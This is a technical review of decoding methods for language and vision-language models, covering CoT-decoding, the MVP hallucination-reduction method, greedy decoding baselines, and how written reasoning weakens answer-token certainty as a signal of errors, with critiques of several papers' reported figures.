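On the first 100 GSM8K problems, PaLM-2 Large got 44% right with greedy decoding. Wang and Zhou generated ten paths per problem and compared ways to choose among them. Choosing the path with the highest probability lowered accuracy to 37%, while adjusting that probability for length raised it to 51%. Choosing by the answer's margin raised it to 72%. On questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, choosing by margin raised accuracy from 57% to 95%, while choosing by probability gave 55% without the length adjustment and 57% with it.

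The comparison doesn't show that a margin is better than a probability, because the probability scores covered the whole output while the margin covered only the answer. Most of the improvement may come from scoring only the answer tokens.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test and also found gains on pre-trained models. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.5% to 21.9% for Mistral 7B, from 11.6% to 25.4% for Gemma 7B and from 17.9% to 36.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a yes/no task about whether sentences about sport are plausible, only Gemma improved by more than about one percentage point.

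These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) reports that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained to reason at length, averaged 86.2% accuracy per attempt on 300 GSM8K problems.

### Results on instruction-tuned models

Instruction-tuned models often reason without any special decoding, so they have much less need for the method. Wang and Zhou report that it still raised the accuracy of an early instruction-tuned model, Mistral 7B, from 31.2% to 38.2% on GSM8K and from 37.8% to 66.5% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. They found that the model still sometimes answered directly, and that branching could get it to reason in those cases.

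In *Soft Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared first-token branching with random sampling on 200 GSM8K problems. They drew five outputs per problem and used majority voting for both methods, so their results test branching but not selection by margin. The sampling column shows the best result from three temperatures, which slightly favours sampling.

| Instruction-tuned model | One greedy path | Branching | Sampling |
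|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53.0% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.5% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0% | 47.3% | 55.1% |

Branching matched sampling on two models and did clearly worse on the third. When the prompt included worked examples, branching did slightly worse than sampling on all three. The advantage over sampling that Wang and Zhou saw on pre-trained models therefore disappeared, at least when the answer was chosen by a plain vote.

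*Flaming-hot Initiation with Regular Execution Sampling for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes FIRE, a variant of branching that draws the first token at a very high temperature and the rest normally. With Qwen2 7B on GSM8K, the chance that at least one of ten answers was right rose from 92.6% to 95.6%, but the accuracy of a single answer fell from 67.0% to 65.7%. On a set of programming tasks, the chance of at least one success in ten rose from 82.8% to 86.6%, but single-answer accuracy fell much further, from 61.2% to 50.6%. On harder maths problems, both measures improved for Qwen2. In general, unusual first tokens add right answers to the pool along with more wrong ones, so the benefit depends on how well the selection rule works.

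Choosing branches by the margin itself gave mixed results with an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. In *Dialogue Ontology Relation Extraction via Constrained Chain-of-Thought Decoding*, Vukovic, Arps and colleagues (2024) had the model read dialogues and list relations between terms, for example that a hotel has a price range. They generated five branches and kept the one with the highest mean margin over its relations. With one worked example in the prompt, this raised the F1 score from 7.4 to 9.2. After fine-tuning on similar dialogues, it lowered the score from 10.9 to 10.6, because the chosen branches were slightly more precise but the share of relations found fell from 28.8% to 17.6%. Performance was poor throughout, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

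### Does the margin pick out right answers, or reasoning?

Wang and Zhou observed that paths with reasoning usually end in answers with a higher margin, and designed CoT-decoding to extract those paths. The most certain path contained reasoning for 88 of 100 GSM8K problems. Favoring paths with reasoning could explain the gains even if the margin gave no further information about which answers are right.

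Suppose that answers after reasoning are right 60% of the time and always have a margin of 0.9, while direct answers are right 10% of the time and always have a margin of 0.1. If the greedy path answers directly and some other path reasons, choosing the answer with the highest margin raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 60%. If every path reasons, all the margins are equal, so choosing by margin is no better than choosing at random.

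Wang and Zhou's own figures contain hints of this. If the 88% of chosen paths that contained reasoning and the 72% accuracy come from the same run, at least 16 of the 100 chosen paths had reasoning and were still wrong. In their printed paths for the question of whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the margin separated paths that reasoned from paths that answered directly, but it did not separate right from wrong among the direct answers. Two paths first named the year, 1964, and answered "even" with margins of 0.949 and 0.978. Of the four that answered directly, the two that were right had margins of 0.207 and 0.0, and the two that were wrong had margins of 0.198 and 0.117.

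Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Multiple Choice Questions*. They gave seven text models a broad exam with and without written reasoning. All seven put more probability on their chosen option after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong. On questions where a model chose the same option both ways, its accuracy was necessarily the same, yet calibration error rose for every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B. One model wrote that all four options were symptoms of anaphylaxis, although the question asked which one was not. It still picked the right option, with about ten percentage points more probability than without the reasoning.

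If the margin only distinguished reasoned answers from direct ones, telling the model to reason should remove most of the benefit of choosing the answer with the highest margin. This happened with PaLM-2 Large, whose gain over greedy decoding fell from 28.4 points to 3.5 with the instruction. For Mistral 7B, however, the gain grew from 15.2 points to 22.7. Either the margin does help to choose between reasoned answers, or this small pre-trained model often answered directly despite the instruction.

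Luo and colleagues examined the other paths for 100 GSM8K problems on which the greedy path was wrong. Among the second-ranked paths, the right ones had an average margin of 0.73 and the wrong ones 0.09, which also seems to favour the margin. But only eight of these paths were right, and the averages don't separate reasoned answers from direct ones. The right and wrong paths at each rank also come from different problems, so the figures don't show how often the right answer has a larger margin than a wrong answer to the same question. The decisive test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question when all the paths contain reasoning.

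### When selection can work

The choice of rule can affect accuracy only when the paths include both right and wrong answers. In Zhu and colleagues' test with Llama, branching produced at least one right answer for 85.3% of the problems, and the vote got 73.9% right, so a perfect rule could have added 11.4 points. When Mallappa sampled 16 solutions to each of 200 competition problems, only 31 problems had both right and wrong answers among the completed solutions.

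Correct answers are rarer among the candidate paths when problems are harder. Wang and Zhou found that PaLM-2 Large could usually produce correct reasoning on at least one path if the solution took one or two steps, but struggled with three or more. On their hardest set of arithmetic expressions, CoT-decoding raised accuracy from 0% to only 16%.

The first tokens also have to lead to different approaches to the question. On the 100 problems Luo and colleagues examined, the path starting from the second-ranked token was right 8 times, the third-ranked 2 times and the tenth-ranked 44 times. The most likely alternatives tended to repeat the greedy path's mistake in different words. GCoT-decoding therefore starts its ten branches from the tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. With Gemma 7B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.5% with the first ten ranks to 21.8%.

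With instruction-tuned models, replacing a stock opening such as "Sure" need not change the reasoning that follows.

Branching later rarely helps. Once a path has begun with a wrong "5", the model seldom recovers, and Vukovic and colleagues saw no improvement from later branches. The exception in Wang and Zhou's tests was the question about birth years, where branching partway through could still lead the model to name the year.

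Varying the first token doesn't help if that token is the whole answer. Branches that begin with "Yes" and "No" then have the same margin, and the rules can separate them only by counting paths or using later tokens.

Finally, a program has to find the answer and recognise when two paths agree. This is easy when the answer is a number at the end of a solution. Even then, when Luo and colleagues measured the margin on a continuation of "So the answer is:" instead of on the last number, the accuracy of CoT-decoding on both sets of maths problems often fell almost to the level of greedy decoding. Fixed options also make the answer easier to identify. On yes/no tasks, Wang and Zhou compared only the probabilities of the two permitted answers, because the model sometimes wrote "We don't know" with high certainty.

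Longer answers are harder still, because two paths can word the same answer differently, and their margins then count towards separate totals. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Luo and colleagues measured how often a reply contained the reference answer. CoT-decoding did worse than greedy decoding on all three models. On Llama 3.1 8B, CoT-decoding scored 40.9%, greedy decoding 60.6%, and GCoT-decoding, which groups answers by meaning, 67.2%.

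## Adding up certainty across paths and image descriptions

Multi-View Multi-Path Reasoning (MVP) adapts CoT-decoding to images. Qu and colleagues posted it in 2024 and published it at COLING in January 2025. Like CoT-decoding, it branches at the first token and sums the margins, but it also adds image descriptions that the VLM writes. It needs no training and no outside tools such as an object detector.

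### How MVP works

1. The VLM writes three descriptions of the image. The "regular" prompt simply asks for a detailed description. The "top-down" prompt asks the model to consider the overall scene and its context, and the "bottom-up" prompt asks it to examine shapes, colours and textures.
2. The program places one description at a time between the visual tokens and the question.
3. For each description, it takes the three most likely first tokens of the reply and continues from each. This gives nine paths.
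4. It finds the answer in each path, such as "yes" or a number, and measures the margin at that token.
5. It multiplies the margin by the probability of the path's first token and by a weight for the description: 0.4 for bottom-up, 0.2 for regular and 0.4 for top-down.
6. It adds up the results for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

As a formula, the score of an answer A is

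S(A) = Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ (p₁ − p₂)ᵢⱼ

where i runs over the three descriptions and j over the paths that end in A. αᵢ is the weight of the description, Mᵢⱼ is the probability of the path's first token, and p₁ − p₂ is the margin at the answer token.

The description weights can change which answer is chosen when the scores are close. Suppose that, after the first-token weighting, "four" scores 0.30 with the bottom-up description and 0.10 with the top-down one, while "three" scores 0.50 with the regular one. With equal weights "three" would win, but MVP's weights give "four" 0.16 and "three" 0.10. Qu and colleagues hardly tuned these weights, which they chose because they judged the bottom-up and top-down descriptions more informative.

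MVP uses the same visual tokens for all three descriptions, so it can't recover a detail that the vision encoder has lost, but it can put more of the available detail into words. LLaVA-1.5 named 16.4 objects per image in the regular description and 36.7 in all three together. The paper does not report how many of those objects were actually in the image. In the paper's own caption test, 48.8% of LLaVA-1.5's sampled captions named at least one absent object. A false mention in a description becomes part of the text that the model processes before the question, and it can raise the language prior for "yes".

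MVP generates three long descriptions and nine replies, while ordinary decoding generates one reply. But the descriptions don't depend on the question, so a program could reuse them for all six of POPE's questions about an image.

### The cup example

In the paper's main illustration, the question is whether there is a cup in a picture that contains a bottle but no cup. The greedy path begins with "Yes" and has a margin of only 0.02. The path that begins with "Based" ends in "no" with a margin of 0.92, and the path that begins with "The" ends in "yes" with a margin of 0.45.

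A majority vote picks "yes" by two paths to one, but the sum of margins picks "no" by 0.92 to 0.47. The sum leaves out the first-token weights, for which the paper gives no values. The table adds two invented sets of weights.

| Path | Answer | Margin | Similar weights | Lopsided weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.02 | 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 |
| 2 | no | 0.92 | 0.28 × 0.92 = 0.258 | 0.02 × 0.92 = 0.018 |
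| 3 | yes | 0.45 | 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.090 | 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009 |
| Total for "yes" | | | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| Total for "no" | | | 0.258 | 0.018 |

The lopsided weights reverse the result because the greedy path's opening is 45 times as probable as the others. But these weights can't apply to the published example, because the greedy path's answer is its first token. Its margin of 0.02 is therefore also the gap between the probabilities of "Yes" and "Based", so their weights must be almost equal. For "yes" to win, "The" would have to be nearly twice as probable as "Based", although it ranks below it. The reversal could happen only if the greedy reply opened with a word other than the answer and gave the answer later, as in "Answer: Yes".

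### What the first-token weight does

The same reasoning shows that branching alone often can't change MVP's answer to a yes/no question. Suppose the greedy reply starts with "Yes" at probability a, and the second most likely token has probability b. The greedy path then scores a(a − b), and the other two paths can score at most 1 − a between them, even with perfect margins. Since b is at most 1 − a, those paths can't overturn the greedy answer if a is above 0.71, though other image descriptions can still outvote it.

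The weight also breaks the tie between branches that begin with "Yes" and "No". Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.30, so both margins are 0.30. A third path, whose opening has a probability of only 0.05, ends in "no" with a margin of 0.50. Without the weights, this unlikely path decides the answer, and "no" wins by 0.80 to 0.30. With them, "yes" wins by 0.18 to 0.115.

This probably helps explain why results got worse when Qu and colleagues removed the weight. They tested the branching with the regular description only, on POPE's random and adversarial questions. F1 was highest with three paths, and they attributed the lack of improvement beyond that to first tokens with tiny probabilities. Choosing the answer with the single highest score did much worse than adding up the scores, in line with the results for CoT-decoding on maths problems.

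### Reported results

Qu and colleagues tested four VLMs from 2023, each built on a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives POPE accuracy in percent on MSCOCO photos, first for the plain model and then with MVP.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3 → 91.1 | 81.9 → 87.1 | 79.0 → 81.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 84.4 → 86.3 | 84.1 → 86.0 | 82.7 → 84.2 | 1.8 |
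| InstructBLIP | 80.7 → 90.3 | 78.2 → 79.9 | 75.8 → 80.8 | 5.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 86.7 → 91.1 | 83.7 → 86.3 | 81.7 → 84.4 | 3.2 |

The paper's text overstates the average gains for LLaVA-1.5 about threefold. It reports an "average improvement" of 21.84 points in F1, but this is the sum of the gains on the three versions (9.49, 7.41 and 4.94), and their mean is 7.28. The stated average gain in accuracy, 15.9 points, is also close to the sum of 15.53 rather than the mean of 5.18. The averages in the appendix for a second set of photos are true means.

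MVP had higher accuracy than the plain model, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) and OPERA in 11 of the 12 comparisons on MSCOCO. VCD is the form of contrastive decoding that uses a noisy copy of the image, and OPERA adds a penalty for overconfidence to beam search. In five of those 11 wins, MVP led the next best method by less than half a percentage point, or fewer than 15 of 3,000 questions.

The largest gains were for mPLUG-Owl2 on adversarial questions about two other image collections. Its accuracy rose from 55.1% to 73.4% on A-OKVQA and from 54.9% to 75.3% on GQA. These gains reflect the weak baseline as much as MVP, since the plain model scored barely above chance on both collections, although it scored 81.7% on MSCOCO.

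Total scores on MME's four hallucination subtasks also rose with MVP. Out of 800 points, LLaVA-1.5 went from 565 to 638, Qwen-VL from 587 to 633 and mPLUG-Owl2 from 482 to 590. The paper reports a rise from 380 to 457 for InstructBLIP, but its four scores with MVP add up to 463. At five points per wrong answer, LLaVA-1.5's gain corresponds to about 15 of 240 questions. Existence and count scores rose for all four models. Position scores fell slightly for Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP, and InstructBLIP's 65 is below the 75 expected from random guessing.

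### More correct "yes" answers, and more false ones

Qu and colleagues measured what the descriptions add by testing LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial MSCOCO questions with some or all of the descriptions removed. Accuracy was 79.33% with no descriptions, 80.4% to 80.7% with one, 80.6% to 80.9% with two and 81.50% with all three, compared with 78.96% for the plain model. If the version without descriptions still branched at the first token, as the paper implies, branching and adding up certainty contributed 0.37 points of the 2.54-point gain, and the descriptions contributed the rest. The 0.37-point gain is about 11 of 3,000 questions and is smaller than the variation of 0.52 reported for the plain model.

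Behind the nearly equal accuracies, the answers had changed a great deal. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so precision and recall are enough to work out two further figures:

- share of "yes" answers = recall ÷ (2 × precision)
- share of absent objects that the model affirms = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | Precision | Recall | "Yes" answers | Absent objects affirmed |
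|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 83.06% | 72.75% | 43.8% | 14.8% |
| MVP without descriptions | 74.88% | 88.26% | 58.9% | 29.6% |
| Full MVP | 78.20% | 87.33% | 55.8% | 24.3% |

Without the descriptions, MVP missed far fewer objects that were in the picture than the plain model did, but it affirmed twice as many that weren't. Adding the descriptions reduced these false affirmations, so the benefit of the extra detail outweighed the harm from any false mentions. Still, although MVP is meant to reduce hallucination, the full method made the most familiar kind more common, affirming 24.3% of absent objects compared with 14.8% for the plain model.

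F1 doesn't show this because it gives no credit for correctly answering "no". The version without descriptions scored 0.37 points higher than the plain model on accuracy and 3.45 points higher on F1. The tests of the number of paths, the maximum rule and the first-token weight all used F1, so their results may partly reflect how often each version answered "yes".

The shift also appears on the popular and random versions of the questions. On the popular version, MVP raised LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers from 40.9% to 53.2%, and the share of absent objects it said were present from 9.1% to 16.1%. On the random version, "yes" answers rose from 39.5% to 47.0% with no increase in false ones, which is the method's best result. The appendix also shows two questions that MVP got right and the plain model, VCD and OPERA got wrong. One is about a partly hidden chair, and the other asks whether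 six people appear in the picture. The correct answer to both is "yes", so these examples don't show whether MVP perceives images better or is just more likely to say "yes".

### Greedy decoding as a baseline

The plain models in these comparisons drew their answers by random sampling. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that random sampling makes no sense for yes/no questions and gives new methods a weak baseline to beat.

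MVP benefits from this comparison because it always follows the most likely first tokens, which removes most of the randomness from a one-word answer. Switching MVP from sampling to greedy decoding therefore barely changed its accuracy, which went from 91.10% to 91.16% on the random questions and from 81.50% to 81.63% on the adversarial ones. Qu and colleagues did not report results for greedy decoding without MVP.

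Yin and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on the same nine sets of questions, using both greedy decoding and sampling. Their sampling results average 80.2%, close to the 79.8% in the MVP paper, so the two sets of figures are roughly comparable. The table compares their greedy results with the MVP paper's figures, in percent.

| Questions | Sampling | MVP | Greedy | MVP minus greedy | "Yes" answers, greedy |
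|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random | 83.3 | 91.1 | 87.1 | +4.0 | 39.2 |
| MSCOCO popular | 81.9 | 87.1 | 85.8 | +1.3 | 40.4 |
| MSCOCO adversarial | 79.0 | 81.5 | 83.6 | −2.1 | 42.6 |
| A-OKVQA random | 83.5 | 91.2 | 88.6 | +2.6 | 45.1 |
| A-OKVQA popular | 79.9 | 84.6 | 85.2 | −0.6 | 48.5 |
| A-OKVQA adversarial | 74.0 | 74.7 | 78.8 | −4.1 | 54.9 |
| GQA random | 83.7 | 90.2 | 89.4 | +0.8 | 45.5 |
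| GQA popular | 78.2 | 79.4 | 84.0 | −4.6 | 50.8 |
| GQA adversarial | 75.1 | 77.5 | 80.9 | −3.4 | 53.9 |
| Mean | 79.8 | 84.1 | 84.8 | −0.7 | |

Greedy decoding scores higher than MVP in five of the nine comparisons and on average, and it uses one short reply per question where MVP uses three descriptions and nine replies. The last MVP figure, 77.5% accuracy on GQA's adversarial questions, may also be too high. The reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of 74.5%, which would be below that of the plain sampled model.

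The results on MME and captions are similar. On the MVP paper's chart, LLaVA-1.5's scores across all 14 MME subtasks add up to 1,765, while Yin and colleagues measured 1,569 for this model with sampling and 1,825 with greedy decoding. Captions have no answer token, so MVP writes several and has the VLM merge them. This cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 48.8% to 45.4%. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching from sampling to greedy decoding cut this share from 57.4% to 50.0%. Those captions could be longer, so only the sizes of the two drops are worth comparing.

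Greedy decoding results vary between studies. Cho and Kim got 89.1% on the random MSCOCO questions and 85.6% on the popular ones, which would leave MVP ahead by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Their precision and F1 imply that greedy decoding found 88.5% of the objects present, compared with about 76% in the study by Yin and colleagues. Different prompts could explain the gap. The 88.5% figure is close to the 88.3% recall of MVP without descriptions, so that version may be little more than greedy decoding with a prompt that encourages "yes". The 0.71 threshold also suggests this. Only a greedy run with MVP's own prompt could test it properly.

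### Gains from saying "yes" more often

The last two columns of the table show that MVP beats greedy decoding mostly where the greedy model answers "yes" too rarely, and does worse wherever greedy decoding answers "yes" more than 46% of the time. Random questions are also easier than adversarial ones, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the "yes" rate is responsible. But Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in contrastive methods and tested the explanation directly.

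With greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MSCOCO's random questions from 87.1% to 88.6%, and its share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. On GQA's adversarial questions, where the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. VCD shifts answers towards "yes" because the noise in its copy of the image, which is meant to bring out hallucinations, mostly makes the model miss the object and answer "no". Subtracting the scores for that copy then favours "yes", whatever the original image shows.

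They next built two methods that deliberately do nothing to improve perception. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On MSCOCO's random questions, the first reached 87.6% and the second 89.6%, a point above VCD, so a gain of two or three points on the MSCOCO questions is not evidence that a method improves perception. On GQA's adversarial questions, the second method fell to 76.4%.

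Bendre and colleagues reduced the method to adding one constant to LLaVA-1.5's greedy log-odds of "yes". They tested this on 9,000 MSCOCO questions, 3,000 from each of the three versions. The best constant, 0.84, raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, slightly above MVP's three-version average of 86.55%. With this constant, the model answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" exceeds 30% instead of 50%. They chose the constant on the same questions they scored, but fitting one number to 9,000 answers leaves little room for overfitting.

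They also checked whether VCD's adjustment distinguishes false "yes" answers from true ones. It barely did, with an AUROC of 0.523 (chance is 0.5), and it pushed 96.5% of the false ones further towards "yes". A simple classifier could tell from the model's eighth layer whether the object was present, with an AUROC of 0.958, so the information was available in the model.

Neither study tested MVP, whose image descriptions do more than shift a threshold. Adding them raised precision by 3.3 points and lowered recall by only 0.9. Better descriptions also seem to help. Captions from a stronger model, LLaVA-1.6, raised accuracy on the random questions by a further 1.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.0 for InstructBLIP, but by only 0.2 for Qwen-VL and 0.1 for mPLUG-Owl2. The evidence that adding up certainty helps is much weaker, because that part of the method changed the balance of answers far more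 than their accuracy.

### The claimed link between certainty and hallucination

MVP is based on the idea that hallucinations are more common when the answer token is uncertain. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Qu and colleagues write that hallucination "has a strong correlation with the certainty of the answer tokens". The published abstract omits this sentence, but the introductions to both versions include the weaker statement that hallucinations occur more often when certainty is low.

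Neither version measures a correlation between certainty and correctness. The main text gives the cup example and one about counting cars. In the car example, the first path answers "four" with a margin of 0.65 after the bottom-up description and "three" with a margin of 0.03 after the regular one. The paper says this contrast "indicates" the general pattern. The appendix contains prompts, further benchmark scores and the two examples with the chair and the six people, but it doesn't compare certainty between right and wrong answers. The moderate link measured in captions can't replace that comparison, because it concerns flagging errors, not choosing between answers to the same question.

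### Later methods and newer models

Two later methods combine predictions at every token instead of adding up margins at the end. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) alters the image and question in several ways that preserve their meaning. At each step, it averages the next-token probabilities over all versions and writes the token with the highest average. This produces one reply, so there are no separate answers to find and match.

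For yes/no questions, this is similar to MVP. Suppose each version of the input gives a single greedy path, the answer comes first, and all the probability is on "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of p, a path that answers "yes" has a margin of 2p − 1, and one that answers "no" has a margin of 1 − 2p. The total for "yes" minus the total for "no" is then the sum of 2p − 1 over all versions, which is positive exactly when the average p is above 0.5. Summed margins and averaged probabilities therefore always pick the same answer under these assumptions. If the probabilities of "yes" are 0.55, 0.52 and 0.10, the margins total 0.14 for "yes" and 0.80 for "no", and the average probability is 0.39, so both methods pick "no", while a majority vote would pick "yes".

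*Beyond Single Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the second method, Adaptive Token Ensemble Decoding, which runs several VLMs together and weights each one at every token by how uncertain it is. The paper reports fewer hallucinations than earlier methods. Using several models should help with errors that only one of them makes, which nine paths through the same model can't do reliably. But the weighting is sound only if certainty means the same thing in every model, and a habitually overconfident model would get too much influence.

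Newer models also make fewer errors for such methods to correct. According to *SAVAA* (2026), Qwen3-VL 8B without any such method averages 93.2% on POPE's random questions and 88.5% on the popular ones across the three image collections. LLaVA-1.5 with MVP averages 90.8% and 83.7%. Progress has been uneven, since InternVL3.5 8B gets 91.0% on the random questions but only 82.9% on the popular ones.

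Greedy decoding has kept its advantage over sampling in models released after 2023. Bendre and colleagues found that sampling produced a hallucinated object in 31.2% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's captions and greedy decoding in 22.8%. For InternVL3 8B, the figures were 33.5% and 29.4%. Greedy decoding also beat the contrastive methods they tested on both models.

The balance of "yes" and "no" answers still matters. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) reports 85.5% accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on MSCOCO's adversarial questions and 85.6% for the 72B version, so a tenfold increase in size made almost no difference. The smaller model's accuracy and F1 imply that it denied about 24% of the objects that were present and affirmed about 5% of the absent ones, so almost anything that makes it say "yes" more often could raise its score.

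## What written reasoning does to certainty in the final answer

CoT-decoding works partly because paths with written reasoning tend to end in a high-margin answer. But many current VLMs write out their reasoning before every answer, so all their paths tend to end this way. In most tests of such models, certainty in the final answer predicts errors poorly, even when reasoning makes the answers more accurate. How often separate attempts reach the same answer is usually a better predictor.

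### Ranking answers with and without reasoning

Welch and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using four sets of image questions: Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming cat and dog breeds), OK-VQA (short questions that need general knowledge), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level exam questions) and MathVista (visual maths). They tested Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3 9B with and without an instruction to reason. They also tested a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained to reason.

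Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). A program discards answers in order, starting with the least certain, and tracks the error rate among those that remain. A perfect score would discard every wrong answer first, and PRR measures how close the actual score comes to that:

PRR = (area between the score's curve and the random curve) ÷ (area between the perfect curve and the random curve)

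A perfect ranking gets a PRR of 1, a random one gets 0, and a worse-than-random one gets a negative score. PRR depends little on accuracy, so it can fairly compare a model that reasons with one that doesn't. Like AUROC, it compares answers to different questions.

The table gives the PRR of two scores for Qwen3-VL 8B. Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Questions | Score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
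|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Mean token entropy | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 |
| | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | Mean token entropy | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Mean token entropy | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | Mean token entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

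Entropy beats agreement on all four question sets without reasoning, and the order reverses on all four with reasoning. The trend is the same for the other models. Prompted reasoning lowered the PRR of entropy in all 16 pairs of model and question set, and the median fell from 0.52 to 0.18. Agreement got worse in all four pairs that used the pet photos and improved in all 12 others.

Reasoning can still reduce the number of errors that get past a certainty check. Welch and colleagues also measured how often an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all levels of strictness. On MathVista, with entropy as the score, this rate fell from 14.6% to 13.0% with prompted reasoning and to 10.8% in the reasoning-trained model. The ranking of answers by entropy got worse, but accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4% and 80.3%, respectively. With agreement as the score, the rate of accepted errors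 fell much further, from 14.8% to 6.8% and 3.8%.

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) found an even larger drop on 1,000 of POPE's adversarial questions. The AUROC for separating false "yes" answers from true ones by entropy at the answer was 0.899 for the ordinary Qwen3-VL 8B but 0.492, about chance, for the reasoning-trained version. The second figure rests on only 34 false "yes" answers. The reasoning-trained model also gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions, most often when the object was absent, so the comparison may have excluded some of its most doubtful cases.

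The collapse doesn't happen with every model or benchmark. GLM-4.1V 9B, another reasoning model, reached 0.716 on the same questions. On HallusionBench, a harder set that includes illusions, charts and edited pictures, the ordinary Qwen model scored 0.627 and the reasoning-trained one scored 0.662.

*Anatomy of a Lie* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) also found large differences between models. Four VLMs wrote down the visual evidence before answering adversarial POPE questions. The AUROC of entropy at the answer ranged from 0.409 for Qwen2-VL to 0.806 for Idefics2. The AUROC of semantic entropy over ten samples varied less, from 0.673 to 0.751, but it was higher than that of entropy at the answer for only two of the four models.

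Research on text-only models has found similar effects. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning prompts made hallucinations less frequent but harder to detect. In the multiple-choice tests by Fu and colleagues, reasoning worsened calibration over all questions for five of seven models and slightly improved it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

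### Why the answer token becomes easy to predict

When a model reasons before answering, it computes the probability of its answer with that reasoning as part of the input. If the reasoning ends with "so the line is 3 inches long", the token "3" is easy to predict even if the line is a different length. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. In their example, a model answers 3 inches when the correct length is 2, both with and without reasoning. When it reasons, its certainty rises sharply as the reasoning settles on 3.

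The uncertainty has moved from the answer token to the choice of reasoning. Over all the lines of reasoning a model might write,

P(answer | image) = Σ P(reasoning | image) × P(answer | image, reasoning)

Suppose a model concludes that the line is 3 inches long in 60% of its attempts and 2 inches long in the other 40%, and gives its answer token a probability of 0.99 each time. The overall probability of "3" is still only about 60%. Agreement across repeated samples estimates this overall probability, which helps explain why agreement remains more informative than answer-token certainty when the model reasons before answering.

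Several observations by Welch and colleagues fit this account. On MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose during reasoning at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Answers mentioned more often in the reasoning had higher certainty, even among wrong answers. The length of the reasoning can't explain the rise, because longer reasoning went with lower certainty. The researchers also tested Qwen3-VL 8B on 200 MathVista questions, repeatedly asking it to reason and answer again in the same conversation. After one round, the certainty of its answers was almost complete.

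If written reasoning raised certainty equally for right and wrong answers, their ranking would stay the same. But a probability can't exceed 1. If right answers start at 0.90 and wrong ones at 0.60, and reasoning pushes both close to 0.99, little difference is left. The ranking may then depend more on how plainly each piece of reasoning states its conclusion than on whether the conclusion is right.

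Differences within that narrow range can still be informative. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a text model chose a wrong option with a probability of 94% after coherent but mistaken reasoning, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning.

Written reasoning doesn't always determine the final answer. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, Idefics2 wrote that a motorcycle was parked in the image, then answered that there was none. The answer was correct, because the photo showed only a cyclist.

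### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

Welch and colleagues tested the mechanism directly on 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL 8B's reasoning mentioned its final answer. They replaced every exact mention with a mask and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens in the reasoning. They repeated the test on MathVista. The table gives the PRR in each condition.

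| Questions | Score | No reasoning | Reasoning | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | Sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| OK-VQA | Mean token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |
| MathVista | Sequence probability | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| MathVista | Mean token entropy | 0.526 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.010 |

On OK-VQA, masking explicit mentions of the answer in the reasoning recovered 94% of the loss in ranking quality for sequence probability and 63% for entropy. Random masking recovered far less, so these mentions were a major cause of the poor ranking. The answers were the same before and after masking, so a change in accuracy can't explain the improvement.

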